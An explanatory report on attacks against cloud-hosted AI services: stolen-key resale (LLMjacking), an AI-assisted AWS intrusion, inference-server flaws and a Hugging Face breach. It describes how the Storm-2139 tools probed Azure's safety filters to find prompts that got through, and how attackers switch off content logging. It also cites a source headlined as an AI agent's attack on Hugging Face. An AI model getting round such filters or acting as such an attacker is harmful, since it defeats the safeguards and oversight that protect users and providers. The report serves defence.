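# Security of Cloud-Hosted AI Systems Against Intrusion and Denial-of-Service Attacks

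## How an AI system runs in the cloud and where it can be attacked

Most people who use a large AI model don't run it themselves. The model runs in a data centre, on computers that its developer owns or rents, and other programs send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). A company that wants a customer-service assistant, for example, writes the assistant's software and pays a model provider for the answers. Renting computing over the internet in this way is called cloud computing, and a customer who shares a cloud service with other customers is called a tenant.

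Attacks on such a service fall into two categories. Intrusion is unauthorised access to a system, its data or its computing capacity. Denial of service (DoS) makes a service slow or unavailable to legitimate users; when the attack comes from many machines at once, it is a distributed denial of service (DDoS). Both have affected ordinary websites for decades, but the systems behind an AI model's API are different, and most of the differences appear along the path of a single request.

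### The path of a request

When someone types a question into an application built on a language model, the application adds its own instructions and perhaps the earlier conversation. It then sends the whole prompt to the model's provider with an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify the caller and often to determine whom to bill.

The request first reaches the network edge, the outermost servers, which accept the connection from the internet and discard obvious junk traffic. It then goes to a gateway, a service that checks credentials, applies limits and forwards requests. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, each answer a customer receives from one of Anthropic's Claude models comes with two identification numbers, one of them from Azure's gateway. In *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic asks customers to give both numbers to support staff, who may have to trace the request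 through two companies' systems.

The inference server is the software behind the gateway that loads a model onto accelerators (chips such as GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel) and answers requests to it. Its scheduler determines which requests run now and which wait. In vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, new requests join a waiting queue in order of arrival and move to a running queue when there is room (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*).

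Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A request runs in two stages. In prefill, the server processes all the prompt's tokens at once. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. To avoid repeating the work on earlier tokens at every step, the server keeps the intermediate results in accelerator memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. The cache grows with every token and stays in memory until the request ends. The server sends the output back through the gateway to the application, usually as a stream, and the user mainly notices the time to first token, which is the wait before anything appears.

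Akamai, a cloud and network services company, published a small test in which its engineer loaded a seven-billion-parameter model onto one graphics card with 20 GB of memory. The model took up about 14 GB. Each decoding step has to read all of that from memory, and the card moves 480 GB a second, so a single user could get at most 480 ÷ 14, or about 34 tokens a second. The remaining memory had room for a KV cache of about 38,800 tokens, shared by all running requests. When 32 users each sent a 4,000-token prompt, the prompts together needed room for 128,000 tokens, more than three times what the cache could hold.

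About nine prompts fit in the cache. Those users saw a first token within a few seconds, while the wait for the others climbed to around 55 seconds. No request failed, and the server kept returning the success code, so a dashboard that counts errors would have shown none. The test, reported on a company blog, used one cheap card. A large provider has far more memory but faces the same constraint. Servers can pack many requests into each decoding step (continuous batching), which raised total output about thirtyfold in Akamai's test, but they still run out of cache.

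### What sits beside the path

A prompt passes through only part of the system. A single call to another part, the control plane, can have a greater effect than a million prompts because the control plane sets the cloud service's permissions, starts its machines and configures its logging.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from many developers through Amazon Bedrock. In June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic to use its new Claude Fable 5. The security research firm Securosis pointed out that anyone with a suitable key could agree for the whole account with one API call, before the company's security team knew the setting existed. Securosis also warned that the change could appear in the activity log under an unfamiliar source, where a detector built for ordinary Bedrock events would miss it.

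AWS no longer shares the data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps prompts and outputs for the Fable models inside its systems for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. The account-wide setting remains. In AWS's example, the caller changes it with a Bedrock API key, the same type of credential an application uses to send prompts. Customers can write a policy that blocks such changes, but they have to know to do so.

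A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying its developer and without the developer's safety filters. The weights are kept in storage and, while the model is in service, in accelerator memory. Each cloud platform that hosts the model is another place where a thief could steal them.

Activity logs record who called what and when, and defenders depend on them after a break-in. Content logs hold prompts and outputs, which providers keep mainly to catch abuse. These logs are worth breaking into because they collect other people's prompts. Google Cloud may store prompts that its classifiers flag for up to 90 days, and it stores every prompt and response for a short list of its most capable models for up to 30 days. Customer-controlled encryption keys do not cover these abuse-monitoring logs. To protect its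 store, Microsoft separates the data by customer and lets authorised employees fetch only particular flagged records, from locked-down workstations and after a manager approves.

The path is longer if the application is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. Tools are outside services or functions, such as a mailbox or a database. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, the agent's software sends that instruction to the tool's API, and the result returns to the model in the next prompt. One sentence from the user may set off dozens of these round trips. The tool also requires a credential, usually an access token (unrelated to the text tokens a model processes). Access tokens are often issued under OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user within stated permissions.

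### Three ways to deploy a model, and who secures what

Cloud companies share security duties with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* distinguishes security "of the cloud", which is AWS's job, from security "in the cloud", which is partly the customer's job and varies with the service. Microsoft splits an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. The less of the system a customer buys ready-made, the more of these layers it is responsible for securing.

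| Part of the system | Developer's own API | Model on a cloud platform | Open-weight model on rented accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and physical machines | Developer, or the cloud it rents from | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company |
| Gateway | Developer | Cloud company | Customer |
| Inference server and stored weights | Developer | Cloud company, or the developer | Customer |
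| Content logs | Developer | Cloud company, sometimes the developer too | Customer |
| API keys, permissions, account settings | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Application and an agent's tools | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A customer using a model developer's own API sends prompts directly to that developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer secures everything from the network edge to the model weights, and the customer has little way to check how well. The customer controls its API key, its application and whatever it connects to the model.

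The arrangements in the middle column vary considerably. On Bedrock, AWS makes its own copy of each developer's software and runs it in accounts that, according to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer cannot enter. Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models itself, and the models do not interact with OpenAI's own services. Azure customers can run Claude on Azure's machines or Anthropic's, but Anthropic operates the service in both cases, and Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that it acts as an independent processor of the prompts and outputs. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, offers Claude through an API managed by Google Cloud, so customers do not run any machines themselves. In August 2026, the platform's terms still required users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share prompts with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

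Customers who use a model through a cloud provider can't tell from that alone who can read their prompts or which company's breach would expose them. For example, a breach of Anthropic's service might expose prompts sent to Claude on Azure, but a breach of OpenAI's service would not by itself expose prompts sent to OpenAI's models on Azure.

On all of these platforms, the customer still manages its own credentials and permissions. Google Cloud makes the customer responsible for access control, application security and monitoring the application. AWS recommends a second login factor on every account and separate users who each hold only the permissions their job needs, a principle called least privilege. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for responding to incidents in the Bedrock service itself and the customer responsible for those on its own side. The customer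 would therefore have to respond if a key leaked from its code.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A customer can run the model on rented accelerators, which keeps prompts away from any model provider but moves most of the security work to the customer. AWS's *Security* lists the host operating system, the virtualisation layer (the software that divides one physical machine among several tenants) and the buildings as AWS's responsibility. The customer installs, configures and patches the software that runs above the virtualisation layer. Google publishes corrected versions of its prebuilt software images when it learns of a flaw, but the customer has to make sure it is running them.

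Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes a mixed arrangement called managed compute, in which Azure places a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. Microsoft scans the software for the models it sells itself, looking for flaws that could leak data, but it doesn't scan every model in the catalogue.

Setting up your own server is easy, which is part of the security problem. Akamai's engineer had a working endpoint in about ten minutes with five lines of settings, none of which limited the number of requests the server would accept. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products, such as its Copilot assistants, because they leave the customer the least to secure. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, but the table also supports it.

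### What attackers want

Many attackers only want to use the model at someone else's expense. Once they have a working credential or find a server left open, they can run prompts themselves or sell the access. Using or reselling model access obtained with someone else's credentials is called LLMjacking.

Other intruders are after data. Prompts contain whatever users paste in, including source code, contracts, and medical questions. This text exists in readable form at the gateway, in the inference server's memory, in content logs, and in the conversation histories that some services store so that users can resume them. On shared hardware, one tenant might also find a way to observe another.

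Theft of weights threatens only some AI systems. Attackers have no reason to steal an open-weight model that anyone can download, unless the customer has trained it further on private material. But a developer that sells access to a closed model depends on its weights for its business, and it can't revoke a stolen copy the way it can reset a stolen password.

An attacker can stop the service by flooding the network edge with traffic, or by sending a much smaller number of requests that fill the inference server's memory. An attacker can also misuse the control plane, since someone with permission to start machines may well have permission to delete them. A variant called denial of wallet leaves the service running but drives up its owner's bill.

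The last aim applies only when the system is an agent. The attacker wants to act through the model's tools, for example by sending a message from the user's mailbox, copying a file out of a database, or approving a payment.

An attacker can pursue several of these aims from one foothold. For example, a stolen key that permits more than sending prompts may let the attacker run up a bill, read stored conversations and change what the provider logs.

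### How an AI service differs from an ordinary web service

Requests to a language model vary more in the computation they need than requests to a typical website. Most of the Claude models on Azure accept prompts of up to a million tokens, so a limit that counts requests treats a ten-word question the same as a million-token prompt. Output length also varies, and a request uses accelerator time and memory until it finishes generating. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that make models generate very long outputs. In a simulated deployment, five to ten such prompts a minute cut the service's output to about 1% of normal. Wang, Fan and colleagues dispute that long answers alone do much harm to other users on a modern scheduler, and their own attack targets the shared cache. Both groups agree that an attacker doesn't need a large volume of traffic.

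Stolen capacity is also easy to resell, because whoever holds the key to a model's API can use it for nearly anything, while a stolen password for an online shop is useful only for what that shop sells. Many inference servers, including Akamai's test server, have the same interface as OpenAI's API, so a buyer can keep using existing software by pointing it at a new address.

Besides the provider's gateway, a company that uses several models may run its own, so that its programmers do not each need a key for every provider. This also lets the company set limits and withdraw access in one place. But the gateway has to hold working keys for all those providers, and it handles prompts from every application behind it. An attacker who breaks into it can therefore obtain keys and prompts that would otherwise have to be stolen from many separate systems.

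Finally, agents act with authority delegated by their users. An intruder who takes over a web server can leak its stored data and misuse its connections, but the server's designers usually knew in advance what those connections were for. An agent can read, write and send on a user's behalf through whatever tools the user has connected, and it chooses its next action based on the text its APIs return. An attacker who controls one of those APIs may be able to steer the agent without stealing any credentials, and connected services such as the user's mailbox will log the agent's actions as the user's.

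## Stolen credentials and hijacked access to models

An attacker needs only a working credential for LLMjacking and doesn't have to exploit a flaw in the model or the cloud platform that hosts it. The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term in May 2024, after its researchers watched attackers try stolen cloud credentials on hosted models.

### From a leaked key to resold access

Programmers sometimes publish source code that contains a key, or leave a key in a file that anyone can download. Thieves use programs to search public code for strings that look like keys. In Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers planted working AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit to imitate these leaks. Attackers also take keys from servers they have broken into. In the 2024 case, Sysdig traced the credentials to a system whose outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites,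 had a flaw known since 2021.

The type of credential determines what a thief can do with it. An API key from a model developer mostly lets the thief query that developer's models. A cloud access key belongs to a user in the victim's cloud account and grants all of that user's permissions, which may extend far beyond models. Both kinds of key usually work until someone revokes them, whereas short-lived credentials expire automatically.

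The thief then tests what the key can access. Sysdig recovered a script that checked credentials against ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, Google's Vertex AI and Bedrock, without running any real prompts. On Bedrock, the attackers sent a request with an invalid setting. An error about the setting meant the credential could reach the model, while an "access denied" error meant it could not. The attackers also looked for quotas, the limits on how many tokens an account may process per minute, since a key with a higher quota can serve more buyers.

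At that time, Bedrock customers had to request access to a model before using it, a requirement Sysdig called a speed bump. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described attackers who used the victim's credentials to switch on models.

Careful attackers check whether an account logs the content of model calls before they start using it. AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records each call but not the prompt or the answer. Bedrock saves those only if the customer has turned on a separate content log, and an attacker with the right permission can check that setting with one API call. Sysdig found that an attack script referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program whose developers say it won't use an AWS key with content logging turned on, for the sake of "privacy". By September 2024, some attackers were deleting the logging configuration instead, so CloudTrail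 still recorded their calls but the owner could no longer see the prompts.

A reverse proxy is a server that accepts requests from many users and forwards them to another service. In LLMjacking, the proxy's operator loads it with stolen keys and sells access. The buyers never see the keys, and the operator can replace a key that stops working. The model's provider receives the requests from the proxy and charges the owners of the keys.

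Some attackers didn't check whether their prompts were being logged, so Sysdig could read them. About 95% of the prompts were role-play, most of it too sexual to publish. One user was a student at a university in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services, who needed help with a project about chatbots. The sample excludes attackers who checked for logging first, and they may have planned to use the models differently.

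### What a stolen key can cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen key has a quota of 500,000 output tokens a minute and the model costs $20 per million output tokens. Using the full quota adds $10 a minute to the owner's bill, or $14,400 a day. A reseller who sells that output at half the normal price takes in $7,200 a day and pays nothing for the computing.

The thief's customers would have to use the full quota every minute of the day to reach that figure. At 5% of the quota, the bill would be $720 a day, and a large company might not notice until the end of the month, when it would owe $21,600. A spending limit could cut off the thief earlier, if the owner has set one.

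The best-known figure for LLMjacking, $46,000 a day, comes from the same type of calculation. Sysdig published it in May 2024 for Claude 2, which cost $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens. Sysdig took the average, $0.016, and assumed that the attacker would use the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four of AWS's regions at once:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

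Sysdig presented this as a worst case and didn't report that anyone had received such a bill. The average is also based on equal amounts of input and output. If all the tokens were input, the same quota would cost half as much. Long chats tend to be mostly input because the application resends the earlier conversation with every turn.

Sysdig's later figure of over $100,000 a day is rougher. The company's researchers estimated that a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, could cost the victim two to three times as much as Claude 2. FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet, still used both this figure and the earlier one in a September 2026 case report, long after Anthropic had replaced both models. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces the report.

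Counts of actual requests are better evidence that attackers use stolen access heavily. Over several months in 2024, Sysdig detected more than 85,000 Bedrock requests from attackers. On most days there were only hundreds, but 61,000 arrived within three hours on 11 July. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports a much faster burst, described in the security company CrowdStrike's 2026 Threat Hunting Report. In May 2026, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests through one victim's account in two minutes, or over 1,600 a second, before throttling slowed the traffic.

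These counts are hard to convert into money because a request may contain ten tokens or a hundred thousand, and many of the 200,000 may have failed. CrowdStrike didn't publish the victim's final bill. Sysdig, CrowdStrike and Fortinet all sell products that detect such attacks, so they have a reason to publish the largest number they can defend. These figures don't show what a typical victim pays, though the vendors' incentive is no reason to doubt that the thefts happened.

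As well as running up charges, an attacker can use up the quota, which blocks the owner's requests and stops the owner's application from working. Some attackers may want to cause damage for its own sake. CrowdStrike uses the term "cost harvesting" for deliberately driving up a victim's AI bill, a form of denial of wallet. According to Shivam, it was the most common damaging technique against AI systems that CrowdStrike observed over the year, though this ranking doesn't measure losses.

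### Why stolen access looks normal

A stolen key passes the gateway's checks because it is still valid. The request is also ordinary, because the attacker wants the same things from the model as any customer. FortiGuard's researchers concluded that nobody can distinguish such a call from legitimate use at the API level.

Even a burst of strange requests may not stand out, because legitimate use of a model varies so much. A company's customers may ask its chatbot about anything, at any length, and a development team may try five new models in an afternoon. The buyers behind a reverse proxy produce similar variety. In CrowdStrike's case, the requests differed in length and went to several models in several regions, apparently because they came from many of the reseller's customers. The attacker also sent small requests to check that the service was still up, as a legitimate operator might.

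Defenders therefore have to look at the activity around the calls. FortiGuard's researchers suggest raising an alarm about an account's first use of Bedrock only when there is a second sign, such as a newly created user, an unfamiliar network address or a run of "access denied" errors. This should reduce false alarms, but it also delays the detection of a patient thief.

The signs can be hard to connect even when someone spots them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that the security company Darktrace had found failed attempts to list and call Bedrock's models using a long-term access key, followed by an attempt to create a new user. Darktrace also had evidence of a hijacked AI gateway, but it couldn't establish that the two incidents were related.

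### Storm-2139 and the resale of access

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit, and its investigators then found that the keys had been stolen. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It calls the network behind the thefts Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February, describes how the service worked. Users typed a description of an image into a program called de3u, which passed the request to a reverse proxy. The proxy forwarded it with a stolen key to the Azure OpenAI Service, where OpenAI's image model DALL-E ran. The proxy then saved the image on another computer and returned it to the user. Buyers didn't have to write any code or handle a key.

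The tools also helped users get around Azure's safety filters. Azure normally rewrites image prompts to make them safer. The de3u tool tried to prevent this and reported when the filters rejected a prompt, so users could learn what would get through. Microsoft alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. The group could also remove the hidden data that marks an image as AI-generated.

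Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. The proxy software has the same name as the program Sysdig found in May 2024. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The court had already let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, after which some members began to blame one another.

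These are a plaintiff's allegations. Microsoft says in its public statement that the group used credentials "scraped from public sources", but in the complaint it says that it doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all the keys. It claims a loss of at least $5,000, which is the threshold for this type of claim under American computer-crime law rather than an estimate of the damage. An email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a proxy with over 3,500 users and possible thefts of millions of dollars, but it is weak evidence because Microsoft suspects that several of the people who wrote to its lawyers belonged to the network and wanted to shift the blame.

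Prohibited images led to the discovery of Storm-2139, but someone who used stolen access only to generate permitted content might have gone undetected for longer. Microsoft says three of the seven alleged users it listed do not appear to have broken its content rules.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Some resellers don't need a stolen key because they use model servers whose owners left them open to the internet without a login. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes one such campaign. The authors' employer, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated such a server, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026.

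Bots scan the internet for open servers. Machines tied to a website called silver.inc test these servers an average of two to eight hours after they turn up in a public scan. The machines try placeholder keys that programmers use during development and forget to remove. They also list the available models and check the quality of the answers. Silver.inc then sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

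The 35,000 sessions came from several attackers, according to Cohen and Fogel's longer account. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and Bizarre Bazaar. People often take the 35,000 sessions as the size of Bizarre Bazaar alone, and FortiGuard's case report, for example, attributes all of them to it.

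The sessions also took place on decoys, not on real companies' servers. The count is good evidence that attackers quickly find and test open servers, but it can't be used to work out how many organisations lost computing capacity or how much silver.inc sold.

Cohen and Fogel call this the first documented LLMjacking marketplace with complete attribution. Microsoft had described named people reselling access almost a year earlier, so the claim depends on what counts as a marketplace. Unlike the victim of a key theft, the owner of an open server has no key to revoke and has to put a login on the server or take it off the public internet.

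### The eight-minute intrusion

In FortiGuard's case from September 2026, the leaked AWS key already had administrator permissions, so the attacker only had to create a new user, subscribe to models through AWS's marketplace and start sending prompts. A thief whose key lacks those permissions has to obtain them first, which took eight minutes in an attack on 28 November 2025. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed that attack for Sysdig from the victim's CloudTrail records in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*.

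The victim had left credentials in publicly readable storage on AWS, next to documents that an AI application used for reference. The storage had a name typical of AI tools, and the attackers were searching for such names. The credentials belonged to a user who could read settings across much of the account, had limited access to Bedrock, and could edit functions, which are small programs that AWS runs on demand.

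The attackers spent the first six minutes looking around. They then tried to take on various roles, which are sets of permissions a user can assume temporarily. They failed with the two most obvious administrator roles but succeeded with three others.

The ability to edit functions was more useful. Each function runs with its own role, and one existing function had an administrator's role, so anyone who could change its code could make it do whatever an administrator could. Eight minutes in, the attackers replaced the code with their own, which created a new access key for another user and returned the key in the function's output. They needed three versions. The first targeted a user whose name began with "admin" but who had no administrator rights, and a later one produced a key for a real administrator. After 11 minutes, they had created their own administrator account.

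Over the next hour and 40 minutes, the attackers spread across the account. They made new keys for existing users, including one with full access to Bedrock, and copied stored secrets, logs, source code and internal files. They also tried to enter other accounts. Brucato and Clark count 19 identities in the attack, made up of 14 sessions in six roles and five users, so revoking the original key wouldn't have ended it. The attackers also changed their network address with every request, which defeats any alarm that groups activity by address.

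The attackers turned to Bedrock after 58 minutes. They checked that content logging was off, then called nine models from several developers, including Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For some of the Claude models, they first had to accept an agreement on the victim's behalf, which they could do through an API. They made only 13 model calls, so they were probably testing the access more than using it.

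The attackers had apparently planned to keep their access. They left a file in the victim's storage for setting up a web address that would give working Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited it, with no login. They lost their access before they could deploy it.

An hour and 42 minutes into the attack, the attackers tried to rent accelerators. Five attempts to start one of AWS's larger machines failed because AWS had none free. They then started a smaller one with eight Nvidia A100 chips, at $32.77 an hour, or about $23,600 a month by Brucato and Clark's estimate. The attackers shut it down after five minutes, which comes to about $2.73 at the hourly rate. Their script would have started training a model and opened a second way into the machine that didn't depend on AWS credentials. Brucato and Clark couldn't tell whether the attackers wanted to train a model or resell the computing power.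 The attack ended nine minutes later, when the attackers lost their access.

Brucato and Clark believe the attackers used a language model throughout. The malicious code was unusually tidy for something written in minutes, with comments in Serbian and careful error handling. One script tried to download software from an Anthropic repository that doesn't exist, and one session was named "claude-session". The attackers also tried to access accounts with numbers such as 123456789012, which Brucato and Clark attribute to a model's hallucination.

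The nonexistent repository is the most convincing of these signs, since language models often invent plausible names and a person would have little reason to. The account numbers are less convincing because a programmer might leave the same placeholders in a script. Speed alone is weak evidence because the attackers could have prepared most of these steps in advance. But the first function they wrote targeted the wrong user, and they corrected it within about three minutes, so they improvised at least part of the attack.

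## Flaws in the software that serves models

None of these attackers had to exploit a bug in the software that runs the models, but that software has many bugs, and the same few mistakes recur across products. Security researchers list known flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and usually rate their severity from 0 to 10.

### Management interfaces without a login

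Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs across a cluster of machines, and many companies use it to train and serve models. Programmers submit code to run through Ray's Jobs API. The API didn't authenticate users, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run any program on the cluster.

Researchers reported Ray's open Jobs API in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, said in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of five reported problems, and it called all of them bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It didn't fix the Jobs API, which Ray's developers consider safe on a trusted network. They expect users to keep strangers out by other means.

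Attackers were already exploiting the flaw. MITRE ATT&CK (2024), a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the first campaign, ShadowRay, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. The attackers stole computing power and gained access to sensitive data. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, found that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), written for Oligo, describes a second campaign by a different group. The attackers found vulnerable Ray servers by sending out a small job that made any server that ran it contact one of theirs. They then used Ray's scheduler to run their software on every machine in a cluster, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. They didn't need another flaw to spread between machines, because Ray is designed to distribute work across them.

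The attackers used only about 60% of the processors, to avoid notice, and gave their programs the names of ordinary system processes. In one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the attackers' software was using 23.9 GB of GPU memory. The attackers also shut down mining software that rival groups had installed on the same machines.

Infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a website for hosting code. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025. By 10 November, the attackers were operating from GitHub. Their repository there disappeared on 17 November, and they opened another the same day.

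### Data that runs as code

When a large model is spread over several machines, the parts of its inference server have to send each other messages. The sender turns an object into a string of bytes, and the receiver decodes the bytes to rebuild the object. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, can represent almost any object because the data may include instructions to call functions, which the receiver carries out while decoding. Anyone who can send pickled data to the receiver can therefore choose what code it runs.

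Decoding pickles is tolerable if only trusted programs can send them. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for building AI applications, decoded pickles from a network connection that had no authentication. They then found nearly identical code in the model servers vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Lumelsky (2025) named the pattern *ShadowMQ*, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library these projects shared.

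Developers repaired the flaw in different ways. Meta and Modular switched to formats that carry only data. The vLLM developers changed the default to a newer engine that doesn't have the flaw. Nvidia, whose version of the flaw had a severity score of 9.3, now attaches to each message a code that only someone with a shared secret can compute, so the receiver can reject messages from anyone without the secret.

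Lumelsky demonstrated working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but didn't report any real victims. He also found thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library, so that number includes much more than AI systems. Lumelsky says some of the connections clearly belonged to working inference servers, though.

Model files carry the same risk. PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, traditionally saves weights as pickles, so loading a stranger's model can run code hidden in the file. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models and datasets, that connected any computer loading them to an outside server. The site's scanner hadn't flagged either one. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of how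 to arrange them. They don't help with a model that comes with its own Python code, which some loaders will run if the user allows it.

### Servers that fetch whatever they are asked for

When a model accepts images, an application can send either the image itself or a web address for the server to fetch it from. If the server doesn't check the address, an attacker can make it send requests to systems the attacker can't reach directly, such as a database on the company's internal network. This is called server-side request forgery.

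LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving models developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, had such a flaw, CVE-2026-33626, with a severity score of 7.5. Its image-loading function fetched any address without checking whether it was internal, according to the maintainers' advisory quoted in The Hacker News (2026).

Request forgery is worse in the cloud because a cloud machine can usually reach something valuable at a fixed, well-known address, whereas on an ordinary company network the attacker has to find something worth fetching. At that address, the cloud company runs a metadata service that gives the machine information about itself, including temporary credentials for its role. This saves programmers from storing long-lived keys on the machine. The older form of the service on AWS requires no password, because only the machine itself can reach it.

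An attacker can forge a request that comes from the server itself by asking the model to describe a picture and giving the metadata service's address as the picture's location. The server then requests its own credentials. If the reply reaches the attacker, the attacker can use the credentials from anywhere until they expire.

What an attacker can do with stolen cloud credentials depends on the role they belong to. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) warns that machines serving these models tend to have broad roles, which give access to stored models and training data and often to other accounts. From there, the attack continues like any other theft of cloud credentials.

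AWS's newer version of the metadata service requires the caller to obtain a session token first, using a type of request that a simple image loader can't send. Customers can make this version compulsory, and Sysdig considers this the most worthwhile single defence against this kind of flaw. LMDeploy has refused internal addresses since version 0.12.3.

Sysdig recorded an attack on a decoy LMDeploy server in April 2026. In eight minutes and ten requests, the attacker tried to get the machine's cloud credentials, looked for databases and other services on it, and tested whether it could contact the outside world. The attacker also tried an administrative command that disconnects one machine in a cluster from another. By default, the affected versions required no login for this command. Some large deployments run prefill and decode on separate machines, so disconnecting them can stop the model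 from answering.

### Bugs that take the server down

Other flaws don't give an attacker access but can make the service unavailable. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* describes one in vLLM's OpenAI-compatible API that lets a remote attacker without a login cause a temporary outage. Red Hat, which sells products built on vLLM, classes it as a failure to limit how much memory, processor time or other resources a request can use.

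The severity score is only 5.3, and Red Hat describes it as preliminary. The scoring system rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and this flaw affects only availability. The consequences may be worse than the score reflects for a company whose product depends on one inference server. A server that crashes loses every request in the running batch, including those from users who did nothing unusual, and must reload the model's weights before it can answer anyone.

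As a workaround, Red Hat suggests letting only trusted clients and networks reach the server. This suits an internal tool but is less useful to a company that sells access to the public, because its gateway has to forward strangers' requests, which may include the harmful one.

### How quickly attackers arrive

Sysdig saw the first attack on its LMDeploy decoy 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub added the advisory to its main, searchable database on 21 April. News reports repeated the figure as "less than 13 hours". The maintainers had already posted the advisory on the project's own page on 18 April, so an attacker watching that page would have had about three and a half days to prepare.

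The true gap could also be shorter. Sysdig set up the vulnerable decoy only after the main listing, and somebody may have attacked a real server before anyone found the decoy. The figure is therefore only a rough measure of how long owners have to install a fix, but even three and a half days is too short for a company that updates its software once a month.

LMDeploy is a fairly small project, and nobody had published working attack code for the flaw. The advisory named the vulnerable file and the missing check, which was enough for a skilled attacker to write the attack code. Sysdig argues that language models now make this step easy. That's plausible, but Sysdig has no direct evidence that this attacker used one.

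### How many servers are exposed

Counts of exposed servers mostly come from companies that scan the internet, and they vary widely. Lumelsky and Elbaz give two figures for the number of Ray servers open to the internet, more than 200,000 and more than 230,000, up from a few thousand when Oligo first looked. They call this a tenfold increase, although growth from a few thousand to 200,000 would be much larger. Some of the servers are decoys that other researchers set up, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised.

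In 2025, Cisco's researchers found about 1,100 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000. This 160-fold difference does not necessarily mean that exposure grew that much in a few months.

Cisco's count is close to a snapshot because it came from a brief search of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. SentinelOne and Censys counted every distinct host they saw over 293 days. Their total can include a server that was online for just one afternoon, which Cisco's search would probably have missed.

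Computers on home connections also change their internet addresses from time to time, so a scan that identifies machines by address may count the same one repeatedly. For example, 1,000 machines that each changed address once a week would show up as about 42,000 addresses over 293 days. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure growth, even if both are correct, and the number of servers an attacker could use on a given day is probably well below 175,000.

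An exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable either. It may have a login or have no model loaded.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems using a dataset that ran code when the company's servers processed it. The flaw was in software that prepares data rather than in an inference server, but it closely resembles the ShadowMQ flaw because in both cases a program treated untrusted data as instructions.

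According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), an intruder began on one machine that processed datasets, obtained cloud and cluster credentials there, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. It found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets, and it checked that the software it publishes was clean.

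At that time, Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It later concluded that five datasets were the only customer content accessed, according to its more detailed report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

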